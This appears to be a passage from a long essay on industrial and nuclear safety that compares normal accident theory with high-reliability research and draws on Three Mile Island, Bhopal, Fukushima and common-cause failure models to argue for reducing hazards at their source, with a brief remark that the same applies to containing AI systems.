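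The operators had other signs of the leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached about 140°C, and under one of the plant's procedures 93°C indicated that the valve was open. But a small leak had kept the pipe close to 93°C for some time, so the crew discounted the reading. At 4:11 an alarm went off because water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building, but about 100 alarms had already gone off in the first few minutes. Craig Faust, another operator, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

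Shortly after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared damage and, following their training, had switched off all four by 5:41, which left no pump pushing water through the core. At 6:22 someone closed a second valve behind the relief valve and ended the leak, after 2 hours and 22 minutes. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea this was, and Frederick once testified that the crew could not think of anything else to try. Nobody restored the full emergency injection for almost another hour. By then as much as two-thirds of the core had been out of the water, and more than half of the core melted.

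The Commission said the major cause was inappropriate actions by the plant's operators and supervisors, though it also found their training partly to blame. Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He counts four failures, each of which the crew could easily have handled if it had occurred alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device.

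The pressurizer is good evidence for Perrow, because a correct reading misled trained people about something they couldn't see. The word "inevitable" is harder to defend. Water had leaked into the same air system at least twice before, and the owner had not fixed the problem. A light showing the valve's real position would probably have ended the accident early. The Commission thought the accident would have been a minor inconvenience even if the operators had only left the injection pumps alone. Perrow can reply that these remedies are obvious only in hindsight, and that the next accident will need different ones.

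Supporters of defence in depth see a success in the same events. Three of the four barriers failed: the fuel melted, its cladding failed, and the stuck valve let radioactive water out of the cooling system. The containment building, with concrete walls 1.2 metres thick, largely held, even when hydrogen from the damaged cladding exploded inside it that afternoon. Some radioactive gas escaped, but people living nearby received only small doses. But the building was not perfectly sealed. Pumps may have sent up to 30,000 litres of slightly radioactive water into the building next door before 4:39, when the crew shut the pumps off because they didn't know where the water was coming from.

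Perrow emphasises how close the last barrier came to failing. In his view, a newcomer's insight about two hours into the accident kept the rest of the core from melting and possibly breaching the containment. Three Mile Island is therefore a serious failure if we count core melts, but a minor one if we count radioactive releases.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Around the time Perrow's book appeared, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) set out to answer the claim that most organisations running complex, tightly coupled operations will eventually fail spectacularly. They spent time on American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, close to fuel and weapons.

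The work is so complicated that nobody on or off the ship can know every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely. The crew copes by dividing into small groups that each know their own part and stay in touch with the others. The researchers had expected a rigid military hierarchy and were surprised by how flexibly people worked day to day.

This flexibility matters because Perrow doubted that an organisation could combine central and local control. He argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs local control too, because only the people on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. On a carrier, the captain commands, yet the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The crew also duplicates important checks. At least three people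 control the setting of the arresting gear, the equipment that stops a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them.

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, and his colleagues later summarised the habits of such organisations. Their members worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to the work itself. They also prepare to recover from surprises and, in a crisis, defer to whoever has the relevant expertise, regardless of rank. The group's other main example is air traffic control, where controllers handle so many flights that luck is unlikely to explain their long safety record. If people can run such operations safely for decades, Perrow must be wrong either about the limits of management or about which operations are complex and tightly coupled.

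The US Navy launched its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, in June 1963, two months after the submarine *Thresher* flooded, sank below the depth its hull could bear and imploded, killing everyone on board. The programme covers quality assurance in materials, construction, maintenance, testing, certification and training. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, the United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968. The *Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, and the Navy does not know why it sank.

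The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's success, because only three of the 16 losses happened after 1945, or one every six years. Had that rate continued, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines in the 60 years after *Thresher*, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 in 2,000. So the improvement is very probably real, but it's less clear how much of it is due to SUBSAFE, since the Navy was also replacing its older submarines with nuclear ones.

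SUBSAFE also fits Perrow's theory better than it first appears to, because a bad pipe joint that floods a submarine is a component failure, the kind of accident he considers preventable. The programme relies on inspection and certified evidence at least as much as on the flexible teamwork that the Berkeley group admired.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal because it seemed unlikely to fit Perrow's theory. Its commanders feared accidents, its crews were highly disciplined, it had many backup systems, and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion or a war. Serious near misses even there would count against high-reliability theory. Sagan found a long series of them in formerly classified records.

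In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire in flight and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The crash did not cause a nuclear explosion, but it contaminated the surroundings with radioactive material. The base had a large radar to give early warning of Soviet missiles. Part of the bomber's job was to guard against a false alarm by circling within sight of the base, so that if contact with the radar failed, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base or only the communications had broken down.

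It also brought four hydrogen bombs close to the radar. Had the bomber crashed on the base and a bomb exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and the observer at the same moment, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. The danger came from combining measures that were each sensible on their own, much as Perrow's theory would predict. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air on alert the day after the crash.

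Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained such cases better than its rival. According to Perrow, Sagan added that people in these organisations could attend to only some of their problems at once, and that groups within them protected their own interests. Sagan also added that training was often ineffective, that people failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong lesson, and that safety lost out to production pressures and "macho" values.

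La Porte replied that Sagan had tested a straw man of high-reliability theory. His objection is partly fair, because the carrier studies describe how some organisations avoid failure, without claiming that every organisation with a strict hierarchy and many backups will.

A more difficult objection is that none of the near misses led to a nuclear explosion. Leveson and colleagues point out that a reader can take the same near misses as proof of good luck or of a robust system. Counting near misses can't show which reading is right, but the details of each one can help. At Goldsboro in 1961, safety depended on one switch of a type that had failed elsewhere, which looks more like luck than robustness. False alarms are harder to classify. In 1995 a Norwegian scientific rocket looked on Russian radar like an American missile launched from a submarine, but Russia did not retaliate. A follower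 of Perrow can say that sensible individuals rescued a bad system, and a high-reliability theorist can answer that sensible, well-trained individuals are part of the system.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that Sagan's additions replace Perrow's theory instead of extending it, because they bring in power and group interests. The objection is strong because if an organisation fails to learn from an accident when one department wants to protect itself, complexity is not the explanation, and a better-run organisation might have learned the lesson.

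### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both camps misunderstand how complex systems fail. She and her colleagues define reliability as the probability that a part does what its specification requires, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. By these definitions, a chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbours, and a plant that nobody switches on is safe even though it produces nothing.

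Their best example is the *Mars Polar Lander*, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt produced brief false signals in the sensors that detected touchdown. Engineers knew this would happen and considered it normal. But the software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, the software and the engines all did what their specifications required, but the designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact.

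A second computer running the same software would have shut off the engines too. Leveson and colleagues think the high-reliability researchers trust backups too much, because duplication protects against parts that break at random but not against a design mistake that every copy shares. Fault trees also miss design mistakes if analysts include only component failures. The calculated mean time between failures for reactors of the Chernobyl design was 10,000 years.

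Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the usual examples of high reliability are tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the interactions between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. A sailor can safely abort a landing on a carrier because there is usually little other traffic around. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Such a pilot doesn't have enough information to make the safe choice, however good the airline's culture is.

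The organisations that the Berkeley group chose also had the advantage of understanding their technology almost completely and changing it slowly. The carriers were operating in peacetime, so a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. A company that competes by introducing new technology has none of these advantages. *Organizing for Reliability*, written by high-reliability scholars, concedes that the original studies looked at units within larger organisations, such as a carrier's flight operations, which may not represent the whole.

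Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow classifies whole industries when the risk depends on the particular design. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in his most dangerous group, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners have very few accidents. Refineries and mines have much worse records, but he rates their industries as less complex or less tightly coupled. Perrow himself had warned in a footnote of a "possible circularity", because he may have judged a system's complexity partly by how often it had accidents.

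Perrow partly accepts the point about design in his later article. He reports that Canadian reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones, though less efficient, and that air traffic control became less tightly coupled as its methods improved. He recommends redesigning dangerous systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, which is close to Leveson's advice. They differ mainly over how often this will work. Leveson expects engineers to find and control the dangerous interactions if they analyse the system as a whole. Perrow can point to the *Mars Polar Lander*, whose capable designers missed a dangerous interaction.

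### What an accident record can settle

Perrow and the high-reliability researchers agree more than their debate suggests, since both expect careless organisations to have more accidents than careful ones. Only Perrow predicts that among equally careful organisations, the more complex and tightly coupled ones will have more system accidents, that no amount of care will bring the rate to zero, and that extra safeguards may eventually raise it. The high-reliability researchers alone predict that the right habits will give one organisation a much better record than another with the same dangerous technology, and can keep even a complex, tightly coupled operation safe for as long as people maintain them.

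A clean record is poor evidence against Perrow because he says system accidents are rare. Suppose a certain kind of plant has one every 10,000 years whatever its managers do. A hundred such plants running for 40 years would still have a 67% chance of having none. Disasters are rarer still, since they also require bad luck with the wind, the number of people nearby and so on. The chemical release at Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed thousands. Perrow cites an American government count of 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly but were not.

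Disasters don't confirm Perrow's theory either. He concedes that Bhopal, *Challenger*, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not system accidents, because each involved large and avoidable mistakes. That leaves few famous examples besides Three Mile Island, where the owner had also neglected a known fault. Hopkins objects that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents and that its terms are too vague to show which accidents belong.

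High-reliability theory can escape refutation in a different way. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing vessel and sank it, killing nine people. Crew members had not questioned their captain, although their jobs required them to. According to an article in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), the submarine's culture went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". That may be true, but if an accident is enough to show that an organisation had stopped being highly reliable, no accident can count against the theory.

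Both sides have also tended to choose their cases by the outcome. The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, without studying a matching set that had failures to see whether they had the same habits. Perrow's book began with an accident, though he makes a similar complaint about accident investigators, who blame the conditions they find at a wrecked plant without checking how many undamaged plants had the same conditions.

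Some of Perrow's forecasts are easier to check. Shortly after 2000, he wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed a catastrophic accident every month. IATA's figures for 2021 to 2025 show about one fatal airline accident every two months, and not all of those were catastrophes. He was therefore too pessimistic about aviation, but his main claim survives because he had expected most of the accidents to be preventable. He also admitted that the start of 2000 had reassured him. Many computers failed when the date changed, but the failures stayed isolated, which suggested to him that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had believed.

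A fair test would rate the complexity, coupling and management of many similar facilities before anyone looked at their accidents. Perrow reports that Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker found a way to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and that their results supported his theory. Petrochemical plants suit such a study because they have enough accidents to compare, while reactors and nuclear weapons have too few. To apply the findings to reactors and weapons, researchers would have to assume that the causes of small, frequent accidents in refineries also cause rare, catastrophic ones.

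## The case for reducing the hazard instead of relying on containment

Perrow and Leveson both advise designers to make dangerous systems simpler. Some chemical engineers advise keeping less of the dangerous substance. If a plant holds a few kilograms of poison instead of 40 tonnes, foreseeing every way it could leak matters much less.

The idea of reducing the hazard grew out of an explosion in 1974 at Flixborough, England, where a chemical plant leaked cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The explosion killed 28 people and would have killed many more if it had not happened on a Saturday, according to NSPE, an American engineers' society. The plant held a great deal of hot liquid under pressure because only a little of it reacted on each pass and the rest had to go through again. At the time, engineers usually tried to control such hazards with better procedures and more safety equipment. In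 *Inherently Safer Plants*, Trevor Kletz proposes avoiding them instead, on the principle that "what you don't have, can't leak".

Inherent safety is the engineering term for removing or shrinking a hazard so that less has to be contained. One of Kletz's methods is to keep less of the substance, for example by running a reaction in a long, thin tube instead of a large vessel. In theory, a pipe 5 centimetres wide can carry 20,000 tonnes a year, and closing a valve stops a leak. Another method is to replace the substance with a safer one. Waterworks can control acidity with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid, and nobody can add too much because the excess gas won't dissolve.

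A plant that needs a hazardous substance may be able to use a milder form of it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers gives the example of dynamite, which is nitroglycerine soaked into an inert material. Kletz also recommends simplifying the plant. In one case, two workers had to operate valves on different floors, and moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding between them.

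### Bhopal

The worst industrial accident in history, at Bhopal in India, is the main evidence for reducing the hazard. Union Carbide India Limited, whose majority owner was the American company Union Carbide, made an insecticide called Sevin there. One of the ingredients was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. The plant made its own MIC and stored it in large underground tanks until another part of the plant used it.

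In December 1984 one tank at the Bhopal plant, E610, held about 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC). The Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal's judgment in the later criminal case, *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010), gives the plant's output as 3 or 4 tonnes of the pesticide Sevin a day. MIC makes up less than a third of Sevin's weight, so the tank would have held more than 30 days' supply.

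The plant was losing money and was due to close at the end of the month. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), a special issue of the chemical engineers' journal Loss Prevention Bulletin, reports that staff stopped making MIC in October and planned to turn the remaining stock into Sevin. Unrest and a curfew after the assassination of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, delayed this work for a month. Staff then could not empty tank E610. They were using nitrogen pressure to push the liquid out because the original pumps had leaked dangerously, and the tank would not hold pressure.

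On the night of 2 December, between half a tonne and a tonne of water got into the tank. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, reports that the pressure gauge showed 1.1 bar at 10:20 p.m. and 1.7 bar at 11 p.m., just after a change of shift. The new operator thought this was normal, since it was within the usual range and he may not have known the earlier figure. Soon after midnight the needle reached the top of the scale. A supervisor ran to the tank, felt heat coming off it and heard it rumbling. The safety valve had opened, and over about two hours it let out 28 to 30 tonnes of toxic gas, which spread across the city while people slept. The Indian government later counted 15,248 dead and 554,895 injured.

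The plant had several barriers against such a release, and all of them failed:

| Barrier | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C, to slow any reaction | Off since June, with the MIC at about 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Out of use since the cooling stopped |
| Spare tank | Take MIC from a tank in trouble | Available, but nobody used it |
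| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby until the release had begun |
| Flare | Burn escaping gas | Out of action, with a section of pipe missing |
| Water spray | Curb a leak | Too weak to reach the vent, 30 metres up |

Union Carbide's investigators blamed the disaster on the gradual decay of "previously well designed safety measures". In *Impressions of Bhopal*, Macleod (2014) also thinks working barriers could have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe. This is plausible for the refrigeration, which would have given the operators more time. But the designers had sized the scrubber for 3.5 tonnes of MIC vapour, arriving at up to 9.6 tonnes an hour. Even with a full load of caustic soda, it could have neutralised only about 13 tonnes, less than half of what escaped. The flare was also meant for small flows. Defence lawyers argued that nobody had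 expected 28 tonnes to escape in two hours, but that is a weak excuse because a single tank held 41 tonnes.

Kletz argues that storing MIC was convenient but not essential. In an article quoted in Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, he wrote that if the plant had used MIC as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. The Indian government's scientific investigators also blamed the "needless storage" of large quantities of MIC. Within a year, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of similar chemicals, which suggests that they had never really needed them.

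A rule limiting the stock would not have been enough. Union Carbide's guidance was to fill an MIC tank no more than halfway, yet E610 was at least 70% full. Staff can ignore a limit on quantity as easily as any other procedural barrier, whereas a tank that holds only five tonnes would prevent them from storing 41.

### The claim of sabotage

Bhopal is a non-adversarial failure only if nobody let the water in on purpose, and Union Carbide says somebody did. In March 1985 the company's investigators left open whether it was an accident or a deliberate act, and its chairman, Warren Anderson, said "I can't impute malice here at all", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. By December he was calling a deliberate act "the only plausible explanation", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. At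 the time, the company was trying to have the victims' lawsuits dismissed from an American court.

Kalelkar (1988), in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, made the fullest case for sabotage. He worked for a consultancy that Union Carbide had hired, and he claimed "virtual certainty" that someone had connected a water hose directly to the tank. According to Business Standard's *Don't blame us*, the company still maintained in 2010 that the Indian authorities knew who had done it but refused to pursue him because they wanted to blame only Union Carbide.

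The evidence for sabotage is circumstantial. Macleod lists disgruntled employees, a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and signs that someone had altered the logs. Everyone on shift disputes the claim. Most of the support for it comes from problems with the official Indian explanation, that workers were washing out a filter more than 100 metres away and water ran back through the vent pipes. They had not inserted the metal plate that should have blocked the water. But the water would have had to climb 7 metres and pass several closed valves, and when investigators drilled into the pipe at its lowest point two months later, they found it dry. Defenders of the official explanation reply that the hot gas could have cleared the pipe, and that nobody knows which valves were closed.

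Kenneth Bloch, a reliability engineer, offered a better explanation in 2016, which the 2024 issue of Loss Prevention Bulletin sets out. Tank E610 probably could not hold pressure because solid deposits kept a vent valve above it from closing fully. Workers at the plant routinely washed such deposits away with water. They would unscrew an instrument, such as a pressure gauge, and connect the hose to the hole. If they did this above E610, only one hand-operated valve separated the water from the MIC. Deposits could have made that valve feel tightly shut, then dissolved when the water reached them.

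Bloch's account explains both the hose and the missing gauge without a saboteur. It also explains why the workers were there, since they had been trying for days to get the tank to hold pressure. But it is a reconstruction, and it may be too late to prove any version. The Indian side had its own interests, because the government was suing Union Carbide. The state of Madhya Pradesh shut down a judge's inquiry in December 1985 before he could report. One of the Indian side's arguments against sabotage also fails. Srinivas Varadarajan, who led the scientific investigation, doubted that a saboteur would have known what water could do, because the safety manuals found at the plant did not mention the danger. But a 1978 Union Carbide manual warned that water could cause a runaway reaction.

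The Supreme Court of India records that in 2010 the Bhopal court convicted seven people and the Indian company of causing death by negligence. The verdict concerns how they ran the plant and does not settle how the water got in, though an accident is more likely than sabotage. Even if a saboteur let the water in, he was not responsible for switching off the refrigeration in June or for storing 41 tonnes of MIC beside a city. Keeping less MIC would have limited the harm whether the cause was an accident or sabotage, which is unusual for a precaution.

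### Passive safety

Some hazards can't be removed, but designers can at least contain them with barriers that rely on physics rather than pumps, power or people. Engineers call this passive safety. One example is a nuclear weapon's weak link, which fails in a fire without anyone having to act. Kletz distinguishes passive safety from inherent safety. A water spray is an active defence against fire because someone or something has to turn it on. Insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a worker can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back. Using a material that doesn't burn is inherently safer.

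His main example of passive safety is the layout of a water-cooled reactor. Most such reactors need pumps to carry away the heat that the fuel still gives off after a shutdown. Hot water rises and cool water sinks, so if the steam generators are high enough above the core, the water will circulate without pumps. At Three Mile Island the steam generators were only a little higher than the core, and steam collected in raised loops in the pipes and blocked the flow, so convection could not take over when the crew switched off the last pumps.

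Kletz reports that in later designs with a better layout, convection can remove 25% of the heat a reactor produces at full power, about four times what it produces just after shutdown. That is a comfortable margin, and it doesn't depend on an operator's judgment. But convection cooling needs water in the pipes, so the crew at Three Mile Island would still have had to find the leak.

### Distance

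If containment fails, the harm depends on who is nearby. Kletz's rule is that people who aren't there can't be hurt. The Bhopal plant stood close to the old town and a major railway junction, so the gas reached crowded streets before anyone had told residents what to do. Many ran, which made them breathe in more of it. According to United Nations University, lying indoors with a wet cloth over the face protected people effectively. A few kilometres of empty land around the plant would have let the gas thin out before it reached residents and left more time to warn them.

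A safe distance has to be maintained, like any other barrier. Some of the people nearest the Bhopal plant lived in slums that had grown up around it on land set aside for industry. To keep a site remote, a government has to control building around it for as long as the hazard exists. Distance is also less useful against something that multiplies. Gas thins out as it travels, but a few particles of foot-and-mouth virus can start an epidemic.

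### Where the approach runs into trouble

Often the hazard is the reason the facility exists. A reactor has to hold radioactive material, and a laboratory can't study a live virus without having some. Kletz accepts this, calling his methods "aims, not panaceas" and conceding that even the safer reactor designs produce radioactive by-products. But the amount of hazardous material a facility needs depends on its work. At Pirbright, research needed far less virus than vaccine production did.

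Making Sevin did not require MIC either, since an older Union Carbide process produced the insecticide without it. But a substitute has to be judged by all its hazards. The older process also used phosgene, another poisonous gas, so switching back would not have made the plant harmless.

Smaller stocks can also mean more transport. Before the Bhopal plant made its own MIC, it imported the liquid from West Virginia in 200-litre drums. The contents of tank E610 would have filled more than 200 such drums, each of which someone could drop or puncture on the way. But one leaking drum releases less than 200 kilograms. Several small leaks may release as much gas in total as one large leak and still kill far fewer people, because most of the gas never reaches a dangerous concentration in a crowded place. A plant that makes and uses a chemical on the same site can also cut its stock without extra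 deliveries. The risk from transport is a stronger objection where the maker and the user are far apart.

Perrow's theory suggests another drawback to removing the stock. A stock between two steps provides slack, because one can stop while the other carries on. Without it, a fault in the Sevin unit would have forced the MIC unit to shut down too, so the plant would have been more tightly coupled. That is usually worth accepting, because lost production is better than a cloud of gas, but frequent stops and starts have dangers of their own.

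Materials and passive systems can fail in ways designers did not foresee. Kletz tells of a company that copied an existing plant but put the floors 10 feet apart instead of 8, which was enough to stop the convection. Stainless steel often corrodes more slowly than ordinary steel, but chloride can crack it in ways that are hard to detect, so ordinary steel with regular inspection and replacement may be safer, according to Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety*.

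Something similar may have happened inside E610. The tank was made of stainless steel, which resists MIC of normal purity, but the last batches contained 12% to 16% chloroform instead of less than 0.5%. Union Carbide's investigators concluded that the heat broke the chloroform down into chloride, which attacked the steel and released iron that sped up the reaction. Others think the iron came from a rusty vent pipe.

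Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by testing, for example by switching off the pumps in a new plant and measuring whether the water keeps moving. Passive systems also avoid the most familiar failures, such as a pump that won't start or a valve that someone left shut. Managers at Bhopal turned off the refrigeration to save money, which they couldn't have done with convection because it runs without power.

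Companies have nevertheless been slow to adopt safer designs, even profitable ones. Kletz describes a compact rotating device called Higee that could halve the cost of distillation equipment while holding much less liquid. Few companies bought it, because the saving was small compared with the cost of a whole plant and managers did not want to risk delays with an unfamiliar machine. Such changes are cheapest during design. People planning a containment project should therefore ask, before they design any barriers, whether the hazard needs to exist at all, and if so, whether they could reduce the amount or put it somewhere else. The same applies to containing an AI system, whose capabilities they might limit.

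## Natural disasters and the failure of several barriers at once

Most dangerous facilities can't eliminate their hazard, so they still depend on barriers, and designers usually add a spare in case one fails. The spare helps much less if a single problem can disable both. The estimate of one release in a million years for the hypothetical reactor assumed that its two backup pumps, each failing once in 100 demands, would fail independently. Real pumps often share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew, an electricity supply and a basement. This exposes them to common-cause failures, which can begin with a bad batch of bearings, a wrong instruction in the maintenance manual, or a flood.

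### Shared failures in the pump example

Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. They assume that a fraction β of a pump's failures come from causes that disable every pump at once, and that the rest strike each pump separately. If each pump fails with probability p, then:

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.01 and a tenth of failures shared, the sum is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. With no shared failures it would be 0.0001, so sharing makes releases about eleven times as frequent.

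| Arrangement | Chance that every pump fails | One release in about |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, no shared failures | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 years |
| Two pumps, a tenth of failures shared | 0.00108 | 93,000 years |
| Three pumps, a tenth of failures shared | 0.00100 | 100,000 years |
| Two pumps, a twentieth of failures shared | 0.00059 | 169,000 years |

Here, adding a third pump cuts releases by only 7%, because a shared cause disables all three. If the pumps failed independently, the third would make releases a hundred times rarer. Halving the shared failures, for example by buying the second pump from another manufacturer, cuts releases by 45%.

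The model is crude because a shared cause may disable only two of four pumps. Analysts of American nuclear plants mostly use more detailed versions, which estimate separately how often two, three or more parts fail together. They base these estimates on operating records and were still refining them in 2026, for instance by sorting past failures by cause.

To model common-cause failures, NRC analysts look for groups of parts that one cause could disable. The parts in a group are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. A diesel generator and a battery may share a room but have little else in common, so analysts have to treat a flood that disables both as a separate initiating event with its own frequency.

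That frequency can largely determine how often releases happen. If a flood strikes the hypothetical reactor once in 1,000 years and disables the containment and both pumps, it adds 0.001 releases a year. All the pump failures add about 0.00001, so the flood accounts for 99% of the total. Even if the containment survives nine floods in ten, the flood still accounts for about 90%. More reliable pumps would then barely reduce the total.

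### Fukushima Daiichi

Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The reactors shut down automatically, as designed. The shaking cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but the emergency diesel generators started as designed and cooling continued.

The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres and later raised the figure to about 6 metres. The largest wave was 13 to 14 metres high. Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above the sea, and the water poured over the sea wall and into their buildings.

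Ten of the plant's 13 diesel generators stood in basements and needed seawater for cooling, and the wave wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied it. The other three were air-cooled. Two of them stood above the basements, but the water flooded the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. The third, which belonged to unit 6, stood farther inland on higher ground and kept running. Workers also used it to power unit 5, and neither reactor melted down.

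Batteries were the last source of power for instruments and valves. Those in units 1, 2 and 4 were also in the basements, and the flood disabled them. Once the water rose above the site's 10-metre ground level, the plant was almost certain to lose nearly all its generators and half its sets of batteries, however reliable each one was on an ordinary day.

Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam rose from the reactor, condensed in a tank of cold water and ran back by gravity. But its valves needed electricity. Operators had closed one just before the tsunami because the system was cooling the reactor too fast. When the battery power failed, other valves closed automatically. This was a fail-safe to prevent water loss from a broken pipe, but it stopped the cooling. The operators, who had lost many of their instruments, did not know these valves had closed.

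Workers next tried a diesel fire pump, but the pressure in the reactor was far too high for it. When the pressure fell, the pump no longer worked. They then turned to a fire engine, which took about four hours to connect because debris had buried the inlet. Water began to reach the reactor about 12 hours after the power failed, by which time much of the fuel had probably melted.

Overheated fuel cladding reacts with steam and produces hydrogen. By 2:30 a.m. on 12 March, gas had raised the pressure in unit 1's containment vessel to about 60% above the design limit. The pressure then fell slightly as gas escaped by an unknown route. The crew wanted to vent the gas, but the vent valves needed electricity and compressed air. One team went into the dark, radioactive building and opened a valve by hand. Another team had to turn back because of the radiation, and workers opened the remaining valve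 with a portable compressor at about 2 p.m.

At 3:30 p.m. workers restored some electricity from a mobile generator. Six minutes later, hydrogen that had leaked from the containment vessel exploded in the building around it. The debris damaged the generator and the pipes that workers had set up to inject seawater. An explosion at unit 3 on 14 March damaged the pipes again, which prolonged an 18-hour period in which unit 1 received no water. Unit 4's reactor contained no fuel, but the unit exploded the next day because hydrogen from unit 3 had reached it through shared exhaust ducts.

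The fuel in units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and all three containment vessels leaked. At least 164,000 people left their homes. A United Nations committee has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, but the evacuation killed some people.

### The 2008 estimate and the plant that survived

In 2002 a Japanese government body concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off the coast of Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake would produce a 15.7-metre tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, roughly the height of the one that struck in 2011. Managers asked a society of civil engineers to study the earthquake assumption further and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator four days before the tsunami.

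Whether TEPCO's executives should have acted on the figure is still in dispute. The company regarded it as a trial calculation based on an assumption that many experts did not accept. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but the Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, ruling that the executives had not had enough reason to foresee such a tsunami.

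A precaution can be justified with less certainty than a legal finding of negligence. Suppose the managers had given the assumption only a 10% chance of being right, and expected such a wave once in 500 years if it was right. The chance of the wave would then have been 1 in 5,000 each year, four times Rasmussen's estimate for a core melt from all causes, and the wave could have caused meltdowns in several reactors at once. A high sea wall would have been expensive and slow to build, but TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or moved some batteries and switchgear upstairs while the experts argued.

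The Onagawa nuclear plant, which another company owned, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a wave about 13 metres high. Its designers had expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres but put the plant 14.8 metres above the sea. One of them, Yanosuke Hirai, had argued for the extra height. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, partly to build on firmer rock and partly to make seawater easier to pump.

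All three of Onagawa's reactors cooled down safely by the next morning, but the margin was small. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, leaving the site less than a metre above the wave. Water still entered one basement and disabled two of unit 2's three generators. The earthquake also cut four of the plant's five grid connections. The site's height probably saved Onagawa from the fate of Fukushima Daiichi, and the surviving grid connection made it much easier to cool the reactors overnight.

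### Fire, lightning and a hurricane

A shared cause can also be very small. On 22 March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, watching whether a draught moved the flame. The candle set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including over 600 that belonged to safety systems.

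One of the two running reactors lost all its emergency core cooling. The pumps were intact, but their control cables ran through the same few spaces. Operators used a pump meant for the control rods, among other equipment, to keep the fuel under water. The NRC later required plants to separate the cables of duplicate systems with fire-resistant walls, or with enough distance plus detectors and sprinklers. That separation works well against a fire in one room, but it would not have helped much against a wave that flooded every basement at once.

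In June 2007 lightning cut the power to a new building at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta that housed a laboratory of the highest containment level, for agents such as Ebola virus. CDC (2007) told the public that a surge had tripped a circuit breaker for 60 minutes and that nobody had been in danger. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, added in testimony that October that main and backup power had failed together, leaving only batteries for things like emergency lights. The laboratory had also lost one of the barriers that keep germs in, because the system that holds its air pressure below that outside had stopped.

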